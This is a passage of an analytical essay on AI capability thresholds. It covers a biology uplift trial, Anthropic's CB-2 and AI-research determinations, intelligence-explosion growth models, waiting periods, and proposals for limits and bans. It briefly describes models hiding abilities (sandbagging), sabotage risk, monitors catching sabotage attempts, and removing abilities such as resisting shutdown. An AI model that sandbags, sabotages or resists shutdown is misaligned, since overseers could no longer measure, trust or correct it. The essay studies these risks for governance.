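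Researchers had created the underperformance in both experiments, so they knew it was there. A capable model that learned on its own to hide an ability might be harder to expose. Training on good solutions also requires having them, and nobody has them for tasks beyond the ability of the best human experts.

### Test scores and real harm

The most direct evidence on biological risk comes from watching people work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

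Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

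The models of that time clearly did not turn most novices into capable virologists, although they did very well on written biology tests. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time.

The trial also took place between June and August 2025, and developers had released several stronger models before the results came out. Anthropic, which had supported a large laboratory trial, made the same complaint in February 2026. Trials can at least show how far written tests overstate practical ability. If that gap were stable, developers could use it to interpret the test scores of newer models, but finding out would take repeated trials.

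Tests of AI research may also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge all of their work, not only what software can check.

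A factor of 33 would greatly change any threshold set in hours, but developers should not divide every horizon by it. Much ordinary research requires knowledge of a company's code and plans that a test leaves out. A break-in either works or fails, much like the tasks in METR's tests, so benchmarks may overstate hacking ability by a much smaller factor.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

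Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to judge whether its models cross the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 had not, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It held the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

Part of the evidence came from people working with the model on substitutes for weapons research. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

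- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4.
- No team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

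The time saved nearly doubled between two models released about two months apart, while feasibility stayed low. Feasibility matters more for CB-2, because a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 still lacks the rare expert. The results support Anthropic's decision, although they come from a small number of people and from graders' estimates.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but says that Anthropic should state what higher number would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance. Each model does a little better than the last, until someone finds a way around the remaining failures.

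The low feasibility scores make this a serious worry. Fixing one bad step can make a failed plan work, as in the 50-step task described earlier. If these reports score low because of poor judgement about new ideas, a modest improvement in judgement, or an expert user who supplies it, could raise feasibility suddenly, and earlier scores between 1 and 3 would give little warning.

Anthropic's best defence is that it restricts its models before they reach CB-2. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it had judged the underlying model to be below the threshold. If the tests missed a sudden jump in ability, the public would still not have direct access to it. However, the restrictions would not stop a vetted user with bad intentions or someone who stole the model.

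Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz's first point by publishing the deciding score before it runs the tests. For example, it might count an average feasibility of 6 out of 10 as crossing CB-2 and an average of 4 as the alarm level. Those numbers would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could see how close each model came, and the company could not choose them to fit the result. To catch a step change, Anthropic would also have to test the weak skills separately, such as recognising which ideas are new.

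The speed of testing is another problem. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends on labor-intensive exercises. An exercise with dozens of experts can cover only a few of the model versions saved during training, while automated tests can run on all of them. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

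### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's AI research threshold requires a different kind of measurement because it depends partly on how fast the field is moving. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In its February 2026 policy, the company described such an acceleration as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happening in one.

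Even before that policy took effect, it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but said that the decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its wider claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

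In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A few days later Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the AI research threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed.

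The disagreement depends partly on which causes of the acceleration are counted and on the baseline. Anthropic counts only acceleration due to AI. If AI caused between half and all of the extra speed, then on METR's central estimate it raised the pace to between 1.3 and 2 times what it would have been, and only the top of that range would be a doubling. The best score on Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so the total pace could now be nearly four times that of the years just before that date. If every cause counted, that would be well past a doubling.

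It is also unclear what "twice as fast" means. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. If so, two scales could rank every model identically, even though the rate of progress doubles on one and stays steady on the other. A threshold defined as a rate needs a scale on which equal gains in score represent equal gains in capability. The time people would take to do the same research might provide such a scale, but it is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

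Outsiders have had trouble checking these judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. That was long enough for time horizons to double at their recent pace, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime.

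## Keeping a limit effective while systems improve

A test measures a model with one set of tools and a fixed number of tokens. People can later get better results from the same model, with better tools or more tokens, without breaking a limit based on that test. They can also use the model to build its successor, and if AI does enough of that work, the time between new systems may shrink.

### Gains after the measurement

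There are at least five ways to get the ability a limit was meant to prevent while keeping to its wording.

| Change after the test | Example | What the rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | The developer updates a model that has already passed | A new test after every round of training |
| More inference compute | A customer pays for ten times as many tokens | A test at the largest allowance anyone can use |
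| Better tools | A user writes a better scaffold | A margin for tools nobody has built yet |
| More copies | A company runs 10,000 copies instead of 100 | A cap on the chips running the model |
| Cheaper computation | The same budget buys more of everything above | Caps in operations instead of money |

More inference compute is probably the easiest of these to underestimate. In October 2025 Toby Ord found that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from using much longer answers, about 30 times as long in one early comparison. Reinforcement learning taught the models to make good use of this extra length, and also made them somewhat better at answers of a given length.

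Ord then compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as many tokens raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times as many tokens.

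Suppose a limit forbids releasing any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than half the time, and a new model succeeds 20% of the time in testing. If the task behaves like the mathematics test, every tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the odds of success by about four. The developer later trains the model with ten times as much reinforcement learning, which has the same effect as tripling the tokens, and a customer pays for 30 times the tokens. The combined effect is like a 90-fold increase in tokens, and the model now succeeds about 79% of the time. Longer reasoning helps less on some tasks, so a tester would have to measure how success changes with tokens for each dangerous ability.

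Cost limits what most customers can do, since 30 times the tokens cost about 30 times as much. It constrains developers less when they use their own models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more compute than the public does. A test limited to the compute an ordinary customer uses would therefore miss developers' own use, which is the most likely to speed up AI research.

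Running more copies of an AI system is also cheap. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100 chip rented for around $2 an hour and could run about ten workers with GPT-5's abilities, or 20 cents per worker per hour. He noted that the price of computation had historically fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. Even at the historical rate, a tenfold fall takes six and a half years. Better models reduce costs faster than cheaper chips do. Ord estimated that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, and OpenAI released the two models only four months apart.

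Updates between releases can be small. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found two unreleased Anthropic models on a METR chart that share dates with public ones, and took each pair to be one pretrained model at two stages of later training. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If a rule ignored updates of this size, several of them would soon add up to the equivalent of a new model.

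### A growth model for automated research

In all these cases people still do most of the work of making the next model. In September 2026 Chan, Winter and colleagues, whose coauthors include Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked what would happen if AI did all of it. Their working paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

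dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much faster research goes with more labour, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to A. Setting A to 1 at the start and writing *g* for the initial growth rate gives

dA/dt = gA^(1+e), where e = λ − β

The exponent *e* is positive when better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, which is I. J. Good's condition for an intelligence explosion in numerical form. Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^e. When *e* is zero, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When *e* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *e* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A grows without bound by time 1/(ge).

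In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (October 2026) explored this equation with the working paper's central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give *e* = 0.39. They assumed an initial growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The first doubling then takes 3.9 months, the second 3.0 and the third 2.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into 16.7 months. The table gives A for several values of *e* with the same initial growth rate.

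| e | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 16 months | Growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 | Never |
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12 | Never |
| 0.39 | 3.2 | 26 | 4,100 | At 16.7 months |
| 1.1 | Already infinite | Already infinite | Already infinite | At 5.9 months |

The first and last rows correspond to the ends of the 90% interval, 0.727 to 2.094, that the working paper cites for the ratio λ/β. The evidence is therefore compatible with no explosion. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that interval and got a 74% chance that *e* is positive. If it is, the median time to infinite growth is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years.

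No real quantity becomes infinite, and Chan, Winter and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation stops being valid. Physical limits would eventually make *e* negative. The time is also counted only from when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Li and colleagues use the estimates for illustration and say their dates are not forecasts.

An explosion would probably also be hard to recognise early. In the table, A after six months is 3.2 with an *e* of 0.39 and 2.5 with an *e* of zero, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the original pace, would need to distinguish the two cases with at most a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements, or about 6.6 months, and has ten months left on average. If each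 improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine, which takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months. Outsiders would usually do worse because they see only finished models, although an auditor inside the company might have evidence that isn't included in the calculation.

### Capability research against oversight research

A developer could assign some of its AI researchers to oversight. Assigning a fixed share would delay infinite growth but not prevent it. If the share were half, the time to infinite growth would be multiplied by 2^1.4, from about 17 months to 44. To prevent infinite growth, the share has to keep rising. Using the central estimates, Li and colleagues put the necessary share at 47% once A has grown tenfold and 85% once it has grown a thousandfold. The limits on research compute discussed earlier would have to tighten similarly.

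Li and colleagues then let the reassigned researchers build oversight capability, S, which has its own returns to labour and its own growing difficulty. The difference between these two gives oversight its own exponent, e_S. If e_S is smaller than *e*, the ratio S/A falls towards zero as the explosion approaches, whatever fixed share of researchers works on oversight. If e_S is larger, the ratio rises. The share affects the long-run ratio only when the two exponents are equal.

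Li and colleagues argue that spending on safety still has a point despite this result. The result concerns the far end of an explosion, and spending a larger share on safety can still bring important safety work forward or delay the crossing of a dangerous level. They also say that using S/A to measure whether oversight is good enough is a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment. The equations put all of oversight into one number and leave out the possibility of a discovery that makes a whole class of systems easy to check.

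Slowing capability growth does not by itself let oversight keep up. In one of the paper's examples, developers move so many researchers to oversight that capability (A) grows only exponentially, but the ratio of oversight to capability (S/A) still falls towards zero because oversight research gets harder too quickly. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget. Without these measurements, nobody can tell whether e_S is larger or smaller than *e*.

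### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

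Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the acceleration, depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. These figures mostly cover tasks with clear right answers.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

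A doubling of overall progress would mean that the researchers themselves have sped up far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from METR's estimate. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Capability comes from training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of the growth, they now have to improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times.
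2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, getting three times the speed from the same compute takes nine times the labour, because the square root of nine is three.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace keeps rising.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times for each researcher but calls the number very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate. But earlier staff reports were probably too high. In the spring, staff using Mythos Preview put their speed-up at four times, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. Todd translated Greenblatt's figure into only 1.2 times the overall pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produce eight times as much code, but warns that this overstates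 the gain in productivity. Cotra derived the tenfold figure from the doubling, so it isn't additional evidence for a doubling.

### The case that reinforcement learning arrived late

Some of the acceleration may be a delayed version of what happened earlier at OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models caused the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index, when growth nearly doubled, but Anthropic's models showed no such break at the time. Anthropic's growth was fairly steady until late 2025, when it also rose to about twice its earlier pace, and it was fairly steady again afterward. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody had credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's break, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

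If this is right, the two doublings do not multiply into a fourfold acceleration of the whole field, because they happened at different companies. It would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The measured gains are largest in programming and mathematics, which Epoch AI describes as natural targets for reinforcement learning.

The timing does not fit perfectly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before the break. The company may have needed that long to scale up reinforcement learning, but that would leave open what allowed it to do so. METR's team also saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The team thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so it does not contradict nostalgebraist about how the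 acceleration began. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement about 2026.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, fits the public scores quite well. A jump could come from a larger model, and Todd took the fivefold price of Mythos as a sign that it was about five times as large. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major cause, and another favoured a cause outside AI that Anthropic redacted.

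The explanations predict different things for 2027. If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new pace or more slowly. If AI is driving the acceleration and *e* is well above zero, the pace should keep increasing. With full automation and an *e* of 0.39, growth would speed up by 31% with every doubling of A. Partial automation would have a weaker effect, which might not be visible in a year of noisy scores.

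### Compute, experiments and data

The growth model leaves out everything research needs besides labour. Suppose labour and compute for experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's second step, and the λ of 1.40 covers both. If AI multiplied the labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, only half of λ would count, and *e* would be 0.70 − 1.01 = −0.31. Growth would then slow down instead of exploding. However, better methods also let the same chips run more experiments, which restores some of the lost half, and companies keep buying chips.

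Developers may not be able to keep adding chips at the recent rate for long. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing this fast after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, but that the recent speed of progress may mean capability depends less on the number of chips than people had thought. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Ord estimates that developers had increased the compute used for it about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Progress at Anthropic still sped up over the following year, and OpenAI found large new gains in pretraining, so running out of one source of growth did not stop the others.

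Running AI researchers is also getting expensive. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that daily token spending by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks of summer 2026, to $7,500. Five more doublings would bring it to $240,000 a day. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of the listed price, spending can't keep doubling at that rate for long unless the models become much cheaper to run.

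Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give the strongest reply to the argument from bottlenecks. They model several industries at once, so AI can improve the other technologies that AI research depends on, and the extra income it generates pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. However, six years would leave far more time than 17 months to notice the acceleration and respond.

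More researchers cannot shorten a three-month training run. They can try ideas on small models and plan better runs, but they can't be sure a method works at full size until somebody tries it. Such bottlenecks also make AI's effect on research hard to measure. OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by coding agents for every human working day in August 2026, but acknowledged that people still had to steer the work and that bottlenecks remained.

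The shortage of data affects some skills more than others. In programming and mathematics, AI can write new practice problems and software can check the answers, so a faster model can produce its own training material. For work that depends on judgement, people still have to supply or grade many of the examples, and they work no faster than before. AI research needs both kinds of skill, so a system could automate the coding and still depend on people to choose which questions are worth investigating.

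METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot check which bottlenecks METR considered. The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In his weekly summary of 12 November, Mowshowitz agreed that 2027 could be the decisive year but thought many people had overreacted to the report. He advised readers to also prepare for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

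### Waiting periods

Developers can directly limit the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, but wants it to go slowly enough for people to steer it. He proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer uses a new frontier model to build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed a pretraining run.

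Even a short wait changes the growth model completely. If AI researchers always work with software from a time D ago, the equation becomes

dA/dt = g × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

Li and colleagues prove that with any fixed delay, however short, A never becomes infinite in a finite time. During each waiting period the quality of the AI researchers is already settled, so they can make only finite progress, and any finite stretch of time contains a finite number of waiting periods. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord concludes more generally that improvement can become infinitely fast only if the time for one round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

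Growth without infinity can still be extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles over a fixed period, so A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, each step taking equally long. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the delayed equation gives these times:

| Delay | A reaches 1,000 times its starting value | Logarithm of A doubles, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
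| None | 15.5 months | Infinite growth at 16.7 months |
| 14 days | About 19 months | Every month |
| 2 months | About 28 months | Every 4.2 months |
| 3 months | About 33 months | Every 6.4 months |

The table overstates the effect of the 14-day rule because developers already need time to train a model, test it and put it to use. If that takes two months, a further 14 days delays the thousandfold increase by only about two months, while a further 90 days delays it by about a year.

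The wait is useful mainly for what overseers can do during it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a 14-day wait leaves little time to act on the result. Its investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. A rule could also let safety researchers use the new model during the wait. If A doubles every 4.5 months, a three-month wait would give them AI assistants about 1.6 times as good as those available to capability researchers. Companies would then need to draw a workable boundary between safety and capability research, which is as hard here as it is for limits on research compute.

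A waiting period is also easy to get around if it applies only to new models. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems with another, immediate feedback channel. A developer could create such a channel by improving the model its researchers already use, with more post-training, better tools or a larger token allowance. To close this gap, the waiting period would have to apply to any substantial gain in research ability, however the developer achieved it.

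Delaying a pretraining run may make the next jump in capability larger, because researchers keep finding better methods and the company keeps installing chips during the delay. gw explains OpenAI's sudden gains in 2026 this way. A developer that delays a run to give overseers more time would therefore also have to limit the size of the next run, or the overseers would face a larger jump than they were preparing for.

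## Fixed limits, limits that rise, and bans

A waiting period slows how quickly AI systems improve but leaves open how capable they may eventually become. OpenAI proposes a limit that rises as safeguards improve. Supporters of a ban want a ceiling below superintelligence. Others would slow development only under stated conditions. The US government opposes binding limits.

### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and Brockman, who signed OpenAI's essay of 30 November, want AI to give people more power over their own lives. They see this as a reason both to build AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. They want to keep building smarter AI because it speeds up science and strengthens national defence. They also think competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But even if developers align a system perfectly, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may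 also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). For example, if nobody could follow the plans of a kind and honest adviser, people would be approving decisions they did not understand.

The essay proposes two principles:

1. Developers should agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits can rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods grows, and as people themselves become more capable.
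2. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer should show that its safeguards are sufficient.

The test for the first threshold should be monitorability, or whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing. OpenAI would measure progress by pretraining loss, alongside other evaluations.

Altman and Brockman do not specify a first limit, a timetable, an inspector or a penalty. They say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but their plan gives governments no role. OpenAI's leaders had asked for more in September, when, according to Constantin, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Pachocki (2026) called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind*.

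Monitorability is a sensible first test because developers can measure it on existing models by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how often the monitors detect them. But detecting what a system does is easier than judging it. A company could have a complete record of how a system designed a computer chip and still not know whether the chip contains a hidden flaw.

The clause about human ability could undo the limit if that ability includes what people can do with AI tools. Suppose a system may score up to 10 points above people, and people using the best permitted system score 4 points below what that system scores alone. Each new system could then score 6 points higher than the last, indefinitely, even if people without tools did not improve. If people with tools scored 10 or more points below the system, the limit would never rise.

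### Whether a limit that can rise is a limit

In a commentary on OpenAI's essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes called the two principles a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". There is a good case for his view. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would judge for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient to raise the limit, and OpenAI has not said what result would count as insufficient. Developers have also reworded their own thresholds as their models approached them.

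The strongest objection to a fixed limit is that anyone who chose the number today would be guessing. Suppose negotiators settle on a minimum pretraining loss of 0.72. If dangerous abilities appear at 0.75, the limit is useless, and developers can cite it as proof that their models are safe. If they appear only at 0.60, people needlessly lose years of benefits, and companies will press for repeal.

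Drug regulation shows that a rule can bind without a fixed ceiling. Regulators set no single maximum strength for medicines, but they reject any that fail their trials. This works because the regulator makes the final decision, companies and regulators usually agree before a trial starts on what it must show, and a drug with no evidence stays off the market. OpenAI's proposal has only the last of these features. So Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, but not about every limit that can rise. Developers could add the other two features without choosing a number for capability. For example, independent testers could run 300 hidden sabotage attempts and let the limit rise only if the monitors caught every one.

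Faisal describes OpenAI's limits as ones that could loosen over time, but a limit might also need to tighten. If new models wrote down less of their reasoning, monitoring it might reveal less, and safeguards that were good enough last year might no longer be. Tightening a limit could mean withdrawing a model that millions of people use, so developers should agree in advance when to do so.

In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls OpenAI's essay excellent but goes further. He expects strong pressure to hand decisions over to a superintelligence once one exists, and thinks all the known alternatives would then look even worse. He argues that it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned one.

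### Ceilings and bans

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a fixed ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high capability, generality and autonomy. He would build "tool AI" instead of systems that have all three. A protein-folding program, for example, is capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is capable and autonomous but can only drive. To enforce the ceiling, he suggests that a system use no more than 10²⁷ operations in training and run at no more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed.

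Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, agrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safer kinds of AI could provide many of the same benefits. But he expects people to lose more by giving up the dangerous kind than Aguirre hopes. The boundary between the two kinds is also hard to police, because a chatbot is already capable and general, and a short program that runs it in a loop can make it fairly autonomous.

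In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise it as follows:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models.
- The agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.
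- People who break the ban face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
- The United States seeks a worldwide ban through agreements, allies and export controls.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Burnham has since called on nations to agree that people must keep control of AI.

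The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, has proposed a treaty with the strictest ceiling. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²² and get approval for them, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It would stay in force until people could develop superintelligence safely.

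These proposals ban quite different things. The table also includes an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Open letter of 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to, and AI able to disempower humanity |
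| Aguirre | AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous |
| MIRI | Any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train |

Sanders and Casar define "superintelligence" well below its usual meaning. Under their definition, a system that only matched people at many tasks would be illegal. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already qualify, because they finish software projects that take people a week and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. A defence lawyer could answer that they still fall short on tasks that require judgement. This vagueness is a serious flaw in a law that carries prison sentences, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not make clear what they forbid. The new agency could write precise tests, but those tests would then set the limit in place of the definition.

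The part of the definition about disempowering humanity describes the harm more directly, but nobody can safely test for it. Testers would have to rely on substitute tests, as they do for biological weapons.

MIRI's ceiling avoids arguments about definitions, but it is very low, at about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If training methods kept improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, developers could build a model as good as GPT-4 within the ceiling after about three years. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to police than large training runs.

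The strongest argument for a fixed ceiling is that its supporters do not need to know exactly where the danger begins, as long as they set the ceiling far enough below it. Nobody then has to decide, under commercial pressure and with ambiguous test results, whether one more step is safe. The drawback is that the ceiling also rules out everything useful between it and the real danger.

### Slowing down under stated conditions

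In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign.

A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested what the brakes might look like. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for the US government:

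1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their models, including those they use only in-house. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. **Compute floors.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. This leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
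4. **A risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the chance that each company's work will cause an existential catastrophe, and every company must stay below a maximum.

They would start with the pause if danger were close, move to the second or third option, and eventually adopt the risk cap.

When results are published, auditors don't have to draw an exact line between safety and capability research, because a company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, companies would also keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which might make the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would start with a floor of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

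The nine-month rule has the largest effect when AI research is moving fastest, which is when they think extra time is most valuable. Compute floors provide most of their extra time earlier. The nine-month rule may appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, since it would change little if they were right. Under the rule, the public would probably get new models before a company's own AI researchers could use them.

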